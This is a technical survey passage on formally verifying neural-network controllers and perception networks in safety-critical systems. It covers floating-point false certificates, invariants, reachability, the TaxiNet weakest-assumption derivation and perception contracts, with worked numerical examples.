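The danger appears much smaller for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that bounds how fast a network's outputs can change as its inputs change. In ordinary 32-bit networks, the false certificates Murray found were for input changes between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are too small to matter. A search of the test images found no false certificates for input changes of the usual sizes. Murray then modified the networks by adding large constants that almost cancel in exact arithmetic. The certificates stayed the same, but 7.9% of those for the CIFAR-10 network were demonstrably false at the usual size.

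His remedy is to calculate how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the region and to require that much extra margin. Most of the networks he tested lost few certificates as a result. Checking the program code directly is not yet a practical alternative. When Manino and colleagues ran eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the tools gave the correct verdict in 11% of cases on average and a wrong one in 3%.

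Verifiers also produce incorrect results. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the organisers counted one for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, including cases where a required counterexample was missing. For a method like CoVeNN, one false proof about part of the network invalidates the conclusion about the whole.

False proofs can also go unnoticed, because the organisers can usually expose them only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported that it had proved all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This may be correct, but the set was a poor test for false proofs because its designers had removed most images with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues name a long-term goal of requiring tools to produce proofs with their verdicts, which would make such results easier to check.

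### Inputs outside the region

A network can satisfy its contract on D and return anything outside it, so a system proof that uses the guarantee must discharge the assumption x ∈ D. For a controller whose inputs are distances and speeds, whether x stays in D depends on the physics, and an invariant for the closed loop may prove that it does.

For a perception network, the camera would have to guarantee that every image lies in D. If D allows each brightness value in a TaxiNet image to change by at most one level, it contains up to 3^216,000 images. That number has about 103,000 digits, while the number of all possible images has about 520,000. Almost all possible images are noise that no camera would ever record, so a better measure of D's coverage is how many of the images that do occur lie in D.

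If the scene becomes two levels brighter, nearly every pixel moves outside its permitted range, although the aircraft has not moved. D also contains countless patterns of pixel noise that the camera will probably never produce. Verifying the network on more such regions covers more neighbourhoods of known photographs, but it doesn't show that the next photograph will fall in one of them. Showing that would require the missing formula for the camera's images.

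The taxiing problems in the table avoid this obstacle by replacing the camera with a second network, which generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, so D can be a range of positions and headings. The proof covers every image that the generator produces for those inputs, but it applies to the real aircraft only to the extent that the generator reproduces the camera's images.

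## Proving a loop safe when the controller is a network

A network's contract covers only inputs in a bounded region D. It can still support a safety claim with no time limit if the closed loop has an inductive invariant inside D, because the network then never receives an input outside D.

### One obligation for the network, one for the physics

Let I be a candidate invariant. For each state in I, the network's contract lists the acceptable commands. The proof has two parts:

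- Network: in every state x in I, the command N(x) is acceptable.
- Physical model: from every state in I, every acceptable command leads back into I, whatever disturbance occurs. I also contains all the initial states and no unsafe ones.

Suppose x is a vehicle's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, positive to the left. In each step the controller moves the vehicle sideways by u, and the wind moves it by d, which is at most 0.1 metres in either direction:

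x(k + 1) = x(k) + u(k) + d(k)

The vehicle must stay within 1 metre of the centre, so let I be the interval from −1 to 1. If |x + u| ≤ 0.9, the wind can't push the vehicle out of I. That settles the physical obligation, and the network's contract becomes

|x| ≤ 1 ⇒ |x + N(x)| ≤ 0.9

A verifier can check this formula without modelling wind or time. The contract also leaves the network a lot of freedom. At x = 1 the network must steer right by at least 0.1 metres, but at x = 0 it may do nothing, or move up to 0.9 metres either way to serve another goal.

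The network N(x) = −0.5x satisfies the contract easily, since |x + N(x)| is at most 0.5. With this network, the smaller interval from −0.2 to 0.2 is also an invariant, because 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. The interval from −0.1 to 0.1 is too small, because the wind can carry the vehicle from 0.1 to 0.15, where a contract for that interval no longer applies.

### Errors that grow with the horizon

Step-by-step reachability starts from the initial states and computes an enclosure for each later step from the one before. If the vehicle with N(x) = −0.5x starts within 0.1 metres of the centre, its distance from the centre is at most 0.15 metres after one step, 0.175 after two, and never more than 0.2. But plain interval arithmetic treats x and N(x) as unrelated, so it turns a limit of r into 1.5r + 0.1. This gives limits of 0.25, 0.475, 0.81 and 1.32 for the first four steps. The proof fails because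 the fourth enclosure extends beyond the lane.

Real tools track much of the relation between x and N(x), so their errors grow more slowly. The errors still accumulate, as Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, so a long horizon requires very precise approximations.

Checking an invariant also involves approximation. Over the whole interval from −1 to 1, interval arithmetic gives |x + N(x)| ≤ 1.5, which is too loose to prove the invariant. Splitting the interval into four equal pieces lowers the bound to 0.75, which completes the proof because the approximation error does not carry over to later steps.

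### A race track, one segment at a time

Ivanov and colleagues combine the two methods, using reachability over short stretches and an invariant at the points where the stretches meet. Their system is a simulation model of the F1/10, a small autonomous racing car, which drives at 2.4 metres per second between walls 1.5 metres apart. Its networks receive only the distances measured by 21 laser rays. Tracks consist of five kinds of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 and 120 degrees.

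Every kind of segment has an entry region and an exit region, which are sets of positions, headings and speeds. The segment's contract assumes that the car starts in the entry region and guarantees that it reaches the exit region within a time limit without touching a wall. The time limit makes this a safety property, so a reachability tool can check it. To discharge the assumptions, Ivanov and colleagues check that each exit region lies inside the entry region of every segment that could come next. By induction, the car completes any track built from the five kinds of segment, however long. Approximation errors can't build up over a lap, because each segment's proof starts again from the full entry region.

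A program found the regions from simulated runs. It proposed boxes, looked for runs that started in an entry box and missed the exit box, enlarged the boxes to include those runs, and repeated the process. The resulting entry region is tiny, requiring the car to be between 0.75 and 0.83 metres from the left wall, head within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead, and travel at exactly 2.4 metres per second. The proofs used slightly larger regions to absorb approximation errors.

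The car has separate networks for steering through gentle and sharp turns, and other networks that use laser readings to detect which segment it is in. The detection networks can be wrong, since a sharp turn looks like a straight until the corner comes within range. The proof covers the whole controller and doesn't assume correct detection, so it includes periods when the wrong steering network is active.

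Straights can have any length, so a fixed time limit doesn't work there. Ivanov and colleagues instead proved that the car reaches a set of sideways positions and headings and then keeps returning to it, further along the track each time. Between returns, the car may leave the set but stays within slightly wider bounds. They only had to prove one cycle, because the model's laser readings on a straight don't depend on how far along the car is.

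All five kinds of segment passed, but verifying the turns took a lot of computing time. Ivanov and colleagues split each turn into 1,000 cases, and the average time per case ranged from 5.8 to 12.2 hours, depending on the turn. The four turns took about 36,500 hours in total, or 19 days on their 80-core machine if every core was always busy. The networks accounted for only about half an hour per case. Much of the difficulty came from the laser rays, because the calculation branches when a ray might hit either of two walls. When the controller received the car's true position instead, each turn needed only 24 cases of less than five minutes each.

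The result shows that the decomposition works, but only for an idealised car. The real F1/10 sensor has 1,081 rays, and the verification effort grows exponentially with the number of rays. The modelled rays are also free of noise, and a physical car would have difficulty holding its heading to within a quarter of a degree.

### Proving an envelope first

Another way to get an invariant is to take one from control theory. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, do this with a logic for programs that mix assignments, choices and differential equations. In this logic, [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every possible run of the program α. A safety claim for a control loop has the form

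start → [(controller; physics)*] safe

where the asterisk means "repeated any number of times". The controller in the formula can be an envelope, which is a program that may choose any acceptable command. Someone proves once, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that the envelope is safe. An existing method then derives a formula for the acceptable commands, and a network verifier checks that the network satisfies it in every state of the invariant. Teuber and colleagues prove that the network then inherits the envelope's guarantee, with no time limit. The guarantee also covers the moments between control decisions, because the physics in the formula is continuous.

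Their running example is a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. Let p be the gap and v the rate at which it changes, which is negative when the cars get closer. If B is the strongest possible braking, the invariant is

p > 0 and p ≥ v²/(2B)

The invariant requires the gap to be at least the distance the car needs to brake its closing speed to zero. In the experiments, the maximum braking B is 100 and the controller acts at least every 0.1 seconds. Suppose the gap is 5 and the closing speed is 25. The stopping distance is 25²/200 = 3.125, so the state satisfies the invariant. But if the car coasts for 0.1 seconds, the gap falls to 2.5 while the stopping distance is still 3.125, and the car can no longer avoid a crash. The envelope therefore requires braking of more than about 21.6 in the initial state.

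One of the networks, with four layers of 64 units, gave a wrong command near this state and caused a crash in the model. About 3% of its inputs led to unsafe commands. Teuber and colleagues trained it further, starting more practice runs from states where it had failed. After two rounds, the only failures left were at gaps below 0.08, where an emergency brake could take over. Verification took 124 seconds.

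Teuber and colleagues also tested four reachability tools on 0.009% of the same states. Only NNV proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to show that the car was safe for the next 0.1 seconds. The comparison is a little unfair, since these tools had no invariant to work with. The researchers then tried to use NNV to prove that the car never leaves the invariant. NNV can't represent the invariant's curved edge exactly, so they left out the states closest to it, which are the most dangerous. With one choice of approximation, even the original, unsafe network passed for part of the state space.

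The guarantee has no time limit, but it applies only while the car stays within 100 of the one ahead. The invariant also contains larger gaps, which the verifier did not cover, so Teuber and colleagues restrict the model to runs that stay within the verified range. To remove this restriction, one would have to prove that the car never falls more than 100 behind, or hand over to another controller when it does.

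The largest networks checked have 270 units each and advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid mid-air collisions. The previous advice determines which network is used next. For an intruding aircraft in level flight, the networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were proved safe. The other six were not, and the tool found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples for each. In one case, the pilot has been told to climb and the network then advises a steep descent, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later. When the intruder may also climb or descend, even the two safe networks have counterexamples. The analysis leaves out the advice "clear of conflict", as the earlier proof of the envelope did.

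The invariant can also come from a second network that computes a Lyapunov function, since the states where such a function stays below a fixed level form an invariant. Mobility Engineering's *Creating and Verifying Stable AI-Controlled Systems in a Rigorous, Flexible Way* describes network controllers with stability guarantees for a simulated drone, a pendulum and a path-tracking vehicle. With a second network, however, the verifier must check both, and there is no control theory to rely on for the second.

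### From one prover to four

Teuber and colleagues use one program to check the network, another to check the physics, and a pen-and-paper argument to combine the two results. Daggitt and colleagues object that no computer checks whether both programs use the same contract. In their language, Vehicle, a user writes the contract once, and a compiler turns it into a training objective, a query for the network verifier Marabou, and definitions for a theorem prover. Vehicle originally supported only the prover Agda, and the 2026 version adds Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

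In all four provers, Daggitt and colleagues proved that the car in the crosswind stays on the road forever. In each step, the wind speed w changes by at most 1, the position p changes by v + w, and the network adjusts the velocity v. The network receives the current sensor reading s and the previous reading r, each off by at most 0.25. Its contract is:

|s| ≤ 3.25 and |r| ≤ 3.25 ⇒ |N(s, r) + 2s − r| < 1.25

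Substituting this into the equations of motion shows that after each decision

|p + v + w| < 1.25 + 2 · 0.25 + 0.25 = 2

The next position is p + v + w plus a wind change of at most 1, so it lies within 3 of the centre. The next reading therefore lies within 3.25, which is the region the contract covers. If the car starts in the centre with no wind, both bounds hold at every step. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that continuous equations would describe the car better than discrete steps do.

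Their second system is continuous. It is a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin, and the theorem is that the concentration in the patient's blood never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the device gives. After each dose the concentration rises to a peak and then decays. The proof requires the doses to be far enough apart for each to have peaked before the next. When the device gives a new dose, what remains of the earlier ones can then only decrease, and the new dose adds at most its own peak. So it is enough for the network to satisfy

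current concentration + peak of the new dose ≤ safe limit

The invariant is that the concentration lies between zero and the limit. The proof exists only in Rocq and is about 1,200 lines long. It uses Rocq's libraries for derivatives and numerical bounds, whereas Agda's standard library doesn't have real numbers.

Daggitt and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units to meet the contract, and Marabou verified it. The theorem only rules out overdoses, so a device that never gave any drug would satisfy it. The contract also covers only body temperatures from 36.5 to 40 degrees and ages from 18 to 89. The invariant keeps the concentration in the verified region, but the proof doesn't show that the patient's temperature stays within its verified range.

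Vehicle can't yet handle the cruise-control example. The formula for acceptable commands contains squares and products, and the tools that can check such formulas don't yet support the standard format Vehicle would need.

### What the prover takes on trust

None of the four provers analyzes the network itself. In Rocq and Imandra, the network is an opaque function, and the contract that Marabou verified is an axiom. In Isabelle, the contract is an explicit assumption of every theorem that depends on it. The final result therefore relies on Marabou, the Vehicle compiler and the prover.

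If Marabou wrongly reported that the network meets its contract, the prover would still accept the proof. The theorem would be true of every function that meets the contract, but the network in the car would not meet it. The proof also assumes that the network computes with exact numbers, so it does not rule out the rounding problems that Szász and colleagues exploited. Someone could also retrain the network and forget to verify it again. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle can guard against this by comparing a fingerprint of the network file with the one it stored during verification, but its links to Isabelle and Imandra lack this check.

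Daggitt and colleagues consider a translation mismatch unlikely because Vehicle's language is so small. They kept the network outside the theorem prover because earlier attempts to represent trained networks inside provers ran into problems with size. They hope future verifiers will output proofs that the theorem prover can check itself.

### Passing disturbances along

The contracts so far limit what a network may do in each state. Naik and Nuzzo (2020), in *Robustness Contracts for Scalable Verification of Neural Network-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, had earlier proposed contracts that limit how much a disturbance can grow on its way through a network. In the simplest case, the contract compares an input x with a disturbed version x*:

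|x − x*| ≤ δ ⇒ |N(x) − N(x*)| ≤ ε

Local robustness of an image classifier is a special case of this contract, which may use other measures of closeness for the inputs and outputs. If one component's ε is no larger than the next one's δ, the contracts form a chain.

To reason about the closed loop, *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts* (Nuzzo, 2021) pairs these contracts with input-to-state stability, a property from control theory by which bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations of the state. In the lane example, suppose the vehicle's estimate of its position is off by up to 0.3 metres. The controller N(x) = −0.5x turns this into a command error of at most 0.15 metres. The wind adds up to 0.1 metres, and the loop halves any existing deviation at each step. A vehicle that starts within (0.15 + 0.1)/0.5 = 0.5 metres of the centre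 therefore stays within that distance.

In methods of this kind, someone has to reduce a requirement on the whole loop to one on the network alone. Ivanov and colleagues argue that this is essentially as hard as finding an invariant. The successes above support their point. The aircraft envelope came from an earlier safety proof for collision avoidance, and the crosswind contract keeps the network close to the formula r − 2s, which would steer the car safely by itself. In both cases, people already understood the control problem well enough to solve it without a network. The network adds better performance within the safe limits, such as fewer alerts for pilots.

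### If the physical model is wrong

All of these theorems are about equations that omit parts of the real system. In the cruise-control model, the car in front never brakes. The vancomycin model treats the body as a single volume of blood.

A small modelling error can mean that a proof no longer guarantees safety. Suppose the steering in the lane example delivers only 90% of each command. At x = 1, the contract allows the command −0.1. The vehicle moves back only 0.09 metres, the wind pushes it out by 0.1, and it ends up at 1.01, outside the lane. The network still satisfies its contract, and the proof remains valid for the original equation.

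One approach is to include the error in the model. If the contract requires |x + N(x)| ≤ 0.88 instead of 0.9, the vehicle stays within 0.9 · 0.88 + 0.1 · 1 + 0.1 = 0.992 metres even with the weak steering. N(x) = −0.5x also meets this stricter contract. Sharma, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2023), in *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics*, observe that methods which train a controller together with its safety certificate generally ignore such errors. Their method assumes bounded disturbances and certifies a tube around the planned path. This approach works only for errors that someone has thought of and can bound, and a generous bound may leave no acceptable commands.

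A proof can also treat the uncertain quantities as parameters. The Rocq proof for the dosing device holds for any positive rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, as long as the two differ. A doctor could enter a patient's own rates and run the verifier again without changing the proof. But the result then depends on how accurately the rates are measured, and this approach doesn't help if the equation has the wrong form.

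One can also try to work from recorded behaviour instead of equations. *Neural Incremental Input-to-State Stable Control Lyapunov Functions for Unknown Continuous-time Systems* (2025) does this and identifies the main obstacle, that samples cover only a limited part of a continuous state space. One has to make an assumption about the states in between, such as a limit on how quickly the behaviour can change from one state to the next, and that assumption may also be false.

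The method that derives acceptable commands from an envelope can also derive a monitor that checks during operation whether the system moves as the physics model predicts. The monitor can detect unanticipated errors, but only after the system has begun to depart from the model, so the controller must still have enough margin to recover.

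## Deriving what a perception network must satisfy from the rest of the system

In the crosswind and cruise-control proofs, people who already knew how to steer or brake safely wrote the network's contract. When the rest of the system has a finite model, a program can derive the contract instead. The program leaves out the camera and the network, lets the estimates take any value at any time, and computes which sequences of estimates keep the rest of the system safe.

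In 2023, Păsăreanu and colleagues derived the requirements for the taxiing system's perception network from the rest of the system. Their 2018 proposal had started from the network instead, with contracts based on regions of inputs where it behaves consistently, and had left open how those contracts relate to the safety of the whole system.

### The weakest assumption

Let M be a component, P a safety property and Σ a set of actions at the interface between M and its surroundings. The weakest assumption A_w mentions only actions in Σ and satisfies, for every component N:

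N ⊨ A_w if and only if M ∥ N ⊨ P

Here N can observe only those actions of M that are in Σ. A_w can be used in the basic assume-guarantee rule because any N that satisfies it keeps the system safe (the "only if" half). It is the weakest such assumption because every N that keeps the system safe satisfies it (the "if" half).

A handwritten assumption may be stricter than necessary, so a component that violates it may still be harmless. But Pasareanu points out in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that the system is unsafe if a component violates the weakest assumption. The quotient plays the same role for contracts, and *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes its use for specifying perception components.

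Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer introduced the algorithm in 2002 in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*. They objected that model checkers were too pessimistic about components, because a checker that lets the environment do anything will report an error even if no sensible environment would cause it. Their method returns one of three results: the component is safe in all environments, it is unsafe in all environments, or it is safe in exactly those that satisfy a computed assumption. In their example, a program takes a lock before it changes a shared variable, and the computed assumption is that the rest of the system takes the lock too.

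### Computing it for the taxiing aircraft

M is now the controller together with the aircraft, which starts in the centre band and points straight. Păsăreanu and colleagues first checked that this system is safe with perfect perception, so that any remaining errors would come from wrong estimates. The controller maps the nine possible estimates of position and heading to three commands:

- Turn right: "left, straight", "left, left" and "centre, left".
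- Go straight: "left, right", "centre, straight" and "right, left".
- Turn left: "centre, right", "right, straight" and "right, right".

(The controller code in the paper has a misprint that leaves "centre, straight" without a command, but the computed assumption groups the estimates as above.)

The algorithm has six steps.

1. Compose M with the error automaton of P, which is a copy of the property with an added error state that every forbidden action leads to. In the taxiing model, the aircraft's own transitions already lead to error states.
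2. Project the result onto the interface. The true states and the estimates stay visible, while the steering commands become unlabelled internal steps.
3. Propagate errors backwards. If an internal step or an update of the true state leads to the error state, the state before it becomes an error state too. For example, if the aircraft is in "right, right" and the estimate is "centre, straight", the controller goes straight and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. After this step of the algorithm, the estimate itself leads to the error.
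4. Determinise. One visible sequence may end in several different states, because internal steps are invisible. The algorithm merges these states into a set, and if any member of the set is an error, the whole set becomes an error. It therefore forbids any sequence that might lead to a violation.
5. Complete the automaton by adding a sink state that permits everything. Actions that M can't perform at a given point lead there. They never happen, so they need no restriction.
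6. Remove the error state and every transition into it. What remains is A_w.

The original algorithm propagated errors backwards only over internal steps. Păsăreanu and colleagues also propagated them over updates of the true state, because the aircraft moves regardless of the network's estimate.

The table shows where each command leads from each of the seven true states that the aircraft can reach. "Error" marks a violation of the position or heading limit.

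| True state | Estimate gives a right turn | Estimate gives straight on | Estimate gives a left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| centre, straight | right, right | centre, straight | left, left |
| right, right | error | error | right, straight |
| right, straight | error | right, straight | centre, left |
| centre, left | centre, straight | left, left | error |
| left, left | left, straight | error | error |
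| left, straight | centre, right | left, straight | error |
| centre, right | error | right, right | centre, straight |

The assumption forbids exactly the estimates that lead to "error". Every other estimate leads to one of the seven states in the table, so these states form an inductive invariant for any network that satisfies the assumption. Each column stands for three estimates, so there are 63 pairs of a true state and an estimate. The assumption permits 39 of them, whereas requiring perfect perception would permit 7.

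Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that the result, A_w, is the weakest assumption when the alphabet contains both true states and estimates. If a perception component N violates A_w, then N has a trace that ends in a forbidden estimate. By construction, M can follow the same trace and reach an error, possibly after one more update of the true state. N must accept that update, so M and N together violate P.

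### Rules for single images

The assumption constrains sequences of estimates, but developers usually train and test a network on single images. A second algorithm therefore extracts local rules, each of which lists the safe estimates for one true state. The rule for "right, right" is:

true state = "right, right" ⇒ estimate ∈ {"centre, right", "right, straight", "right, right"}

In the original units, this true state covers positions 2.7 to 8 metres right of the centre line and headings about 11.7 to 35 degrees to the right. If the aircraft is 7 metres to the right and points 20 degrees to the right, the network may place it on the centre line if it reports a heading of more than 11.7 degrees to the right, or report a heading of zero if it places the aircraft in the right-hand band. Both estimates are wrong, but both produce the left turn the aircraft needs.

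The rule excludes even some small errors. The estimate "right, left" has the correct position band, but it makes the controller go straight, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. In the state "centre, straight", every estimate is safe for one step, so that state has no rule.

The tolerance can make a large difference. With the error rates in Păsăreanu and colleagues' model of TaxiNet, an aircraft in "right, right" gets the correct estimate only about 31% of the time, but it gets an estimate that satisfies the rule about 74% of the time.

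If the camera and network together satisfy all the local rules, they also satisfy the assumption. The converse can fail in other systems, because different histories may lead to the same true state, and a local rule must be safe for all of those histories. Boeing is using the rules to help determine requirements for the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues also suggest training a network to satisfy the rules instead of to match the true state exactly, but they did not try it.

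The rules concern only safety. If the aircraft is in "right, straight" and the network always reports "centre, straight", the aircraft taxis along the edge forever without breaking any rule.

### How the computation grows

Păsăreanu and colleagues used a MacBook Air to compute the assumption over estimates for finer and finer divisions of the position, always with three headings.

| Position bands | States of controller and aircraft | States of assumption | Seconds |
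|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.079 |
| 5 | 261 | 13 | 0.126 |
| 7 | 495 | 19 | 0.098 |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.143 |
| 31 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.397 |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.919 |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.529 |

The assumption stays small because, unlike the model, it tracks only the true state. The 101 bands and three headings give 303 true states, of which the aircraft can reach 301.

Going from 51 to 101 bands multiplies the number of model states by about 4 but the computing time by 28. Giannakopoulou and colleagues identify determinisation as the bottleneck, because the number of sets it produces is, in the worst case, exponential in the number of states. For larger systems, Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest grouping estimates that the controller treats alike. In the coarsest taxiing model, this would reduce the nine estimates to three.

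The network's size does not affect these figures because the computation does not use the network. The same assumption applies to any camera, any weather and any retrained version of TaxiNet.

### When the assumption mentions only estimates

An aircraft in operation has no access to its true state, which is why it needs a perception network. An assumption used as a runtime monitor must therefore mention only estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues show that removing actions from the assumption's alphabet can make it stricter but never more permissive. Without the true state, the assumption has to forbid every estimate that would be dangerous in at least one of the states the aircraft might be in.

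Suppose the aircraft could start in either "left, left", where only a right turn is safe, or "right, right", where only a left turn is safe. An assumption that refers to the true state can require a different estimate in each case. An assumption about estimates alone must forbid all nine estimates, because each leads to an error from at least one of the two starting states, so only a network that never produces an estimate would satisfy it.

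The taxiing model avoids this problem because the aircraft has a known starting state and every command has a single outcome. The past estimates determine the commands, and the commands determine the true state, so the assumption can in effect use a position calculated by dead reckoning. If a gust of wind sometimes moved the aircraft into another band, the past estimates would no longer determine the true state, and the assumption would have to be stricter.

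Even in this model, an always-correct network violates the estimates-only assumption when tested by itself. Given two consecutive images taken from "centre, left", it correctly reports "centre, left" twice. But the assumption starts from "centre, straight", where the first report would cause a right turn into "right, right" and the second another right turn and an error. This sequence could not occur with the network in the loop. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest testing networks on simulated image sequences by checking the estimates against the assumption. Such a test is fair only if the simulator produced the images while the network under test was steering the aircraft from the model's starting state.

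### Learning an assumption step by step

If the other component also has a model, computing the weakest assumption may be unnecessary. Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, build an assumption gradually and stop as soon as it is enough to determine whether the system is safe. *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) says that finding assumptions had until then been a difficult, manual process.

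They use L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning an unknown finite automaton from two kinds of question. The first, a membership query, is whether the automaton accepts a given sequence. L* records the answers in a table until the table is complete enough to define a conjectured automaton. The second question is whether that conjecture is correct. If it isn't, L* needs a counterexample, which it uses to extend the table.

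Here the unknown automaton is the weakest assumption for M₁, and a model checker answers the questions. For a membership query, it checks whether M₁ can violate P when the interface actions follow the given sequence. For a conjecture A, it goes through the premises of the basic rule:

- Check ⟨A, M₁, P⟩. If this fails, A is too weak, and the counterexample goes back to L*.
- If it holds, check ⟨true, M₂, A⟩. If this holds too, the system is safe and the search ends.
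- If the second check fails, replay its counterexample on M₁. If M₁ violates P, the system has a real error. If not, A is too strong, and L* must weaken it to permit that sequence.

The paper's worked example is a communication channel with two components, Input and Output. Input receives an item, sends it on and waits for an acknowledgement. Output receives the item, outputs it and acknowledges. The property to verify is that inputs and outputs alternate. The first conjecture allows "send" and "acknowledge" in any order but never "output". It fails the first check, because an acknowledgement without an output lets Input accept a second item before the first is output. The second conjecture in effect requires an output between a send and its acknowledgement. It passes both checks, which completes the proof.

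Cobleigh and colleagues then replace Output with a version that can accept several sends before it outputs anything. The second conjecture forbids the sequence "send, send, output", but this is harmless because Input never sends twice without an acknowledgement. L* therefore weakens the assumption, and after two more conjectures it reaches the weakest one, which passes both checks.

The search always ends because each conjecture has more states than the last, and none has more than the weakest assumption. If the weakest assumption has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong conjectures. If memory runs out first, the latest conjecture still gives developers a rough idea of what the component needs.

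When Cobleigh and colleagues applied the method to control software for K9, an experimental NASA Mars rover, it used less memory but more time than checking the whole system. The largest model it searched had 464 states, compared with 3,630 for the whole system, but it took 8.639 seconds rather than 0.535. It found that the software violated a property concerning the order in which two components read and clear a shared variable. A year earlier, Giannakopoulou and colleagues had analysed what appears to be the same property of the same software and found that the design satisfied the computed assumption. The later paper does not explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the models differed, since the researchers in the earlier study had translated the developers' flowchart-style documents into a model by hand.

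Later work has made L* more trustworthy. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) uses Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs, to verify an implementation of the algorithm.

The learning method can't be used directly on TaxiNet, because the second check needs a model of the camera and network. Cobleigh and colleagues note that L* can also learn the weakest assumption without M₂ if a conformance test replaces that check. The test compares a conjecture with the behaviour it should describe. The learned assumption is the same kind of requirement that Păsăreanu and colleagues compute directly, and someone still has to show that the network meets it.

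### A requirement without a proof

In the three-premise argument, the computation supplies a contract for the network and proves that this contract is enough to make the model safe. It does not establish Premise 1 for the network. Pasareanu calls a formal proof of that step difficult and perhaps impossible, because of the size of the network and the range of possible environments. The local rules do not remove this obstacle, because they refer to the true state, which is not among the network's inputs. Mitra and colleagues make the same point about similar specifications.

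A real network will sometimes violate the assumption, and the assumption gives no probability that the aircraft will then leave the taxiway. Watson and colleagues, whose 2025 work on the taxiing system shares three authors with the 2023 paper, identify this as a limitation of contracts and use probabilities instead. They also reason backwards, but they compute a different result, the weakest condition on where the aircraft may start given a limit on the probability of an error.

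Other researchers take the network's errors as given. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, Ghosh, Ravanbakhsh and Seshia start with a perception module that may be faulty and construct its assumptions and guarantees together with a controller that can cope with it. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) treats continuous motion and checks a given controller against the worst errors in a set chosen beforehand. These approaches suit a team that can't retrain its network to meet a derived requirement.

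The weakest assumption may also be impossible for any useful network to satisfy. If every estimate in some state leads to an error, the algorithm forbids all of them but doesn't forbid entering the state, because a network that produces no estimate there causes no violation. A real controller can't wait for an estimate while the aircraft keeps moving. Giannakopoulou and colleagues treat an assumption that leaves no useful behaviour as a sign that something is wrong with the component. The taxiing model has no state in which every estimate leads to an error, since every row of the table has at least one safe command.

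That may reflect the model more than the aircraft. In the model, an aircraft in "right, straight" can go straight forever, but "straight" includes headings up to about 11.7 degrees to either side. An aircraft that is 5 metres right of the centre line and points 10 degrees to the right is in this state. At 5 metres per second, it drifts sideways at about 0.87 metres per second and, if it holds its course, leaves the taxiway in about three and a half seconds. Similarly, an aircraft in "right, right" can recover with one left turn in the model, but this state includes aircraft so close to the edge, and angled so far towards it, that no steering can keep them on the taxiway.

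A sound model would have to include every movement the real aircraft can make. With bands this wide, both "right, straight" and "right, right" would contain positions from which no command can prevent an error, so the assumption would permit no estimate in either state. Dividing only the position more finely, as in the experiments, would not remove the drift, because the "straight" band would still include headings of 10 degrees. The model would need finer headings too, and would have to treat states near the edge with a bad heading as ones where an error can no longer be prevented. Păsăreanu and colleagues believe their method extends to models that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, but the 2023 results are all for the discrete model.

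## Perception contracts: bounding the estimate by the true state

The rules computed for the taxiing aircraft list the safe estimates for each true state, regardless of what any particular network returns. A perception contract is a map M that similarly assigns to each real-valued true state x a set M(x) of allowed estimates. Unlike the rules, the contract takes a particular network into account, so M(x) must contain that network's actual estimates and still be small enough to keep the system safe.

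Let h(x, e) be the estimate that the camera and network produce in state x and environment e, where e stands for conditions such as lighting and weather. Given a safe set I and a range of environments, M must meet two conditions:

- Conformity: for every state x in I and every environment e in the range, h(x, e) lies in M(x).
- Correctness: from every state x in I, every estimate in M(x) makes the controller choose a command that keeps the next state in I.

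If both conditions hold and the system starts in I, it never leaves I. Correctness does not depend on the network, so a solver can check it from the controller and the physical model alone. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) gives the general theory. Its theorem also requires the physical model to allow every movement of the real vehicle.

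### Less tolerance near the edge of the lane

In the earlier lane example, the vehicle must stay within 1 metre of the centre, and the wind moves it by up to 0.1 metres per step. Suppose the controller has only the network's estimate x̂ of the position x, and commands −0.5x̂. The vehicle stays in its lane if |x − 0.5x̂| ≤ 0.9, and this contract ensures that it does:

M(x) = all estimates x̂ with |x̂ − x| ≤ 1.8 − |x|

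This holds because x − 0.5x̂ equals 0.5x − 0.5(x̂ − x), which has magnitude at most 0.5|x| + 0.5(1.8 − |x|) = 0.9.

The estimate may be off by 1.8 metres when the vehicle is in the centre, by 1.3 metres when it is halfway to the edge, and by 0.8 metres at the edge. If the vehicle is at x = 1 and the network returns 0.1, the controller moves it back by only 0.05 metres, and the wind can push it out of the lane. A contract with the same tolerance everywhere could allow errors of at most 0.8 metres, so it would reject a network that is sometimes off by 1.5 metres in the centre but accurate towards the edges.

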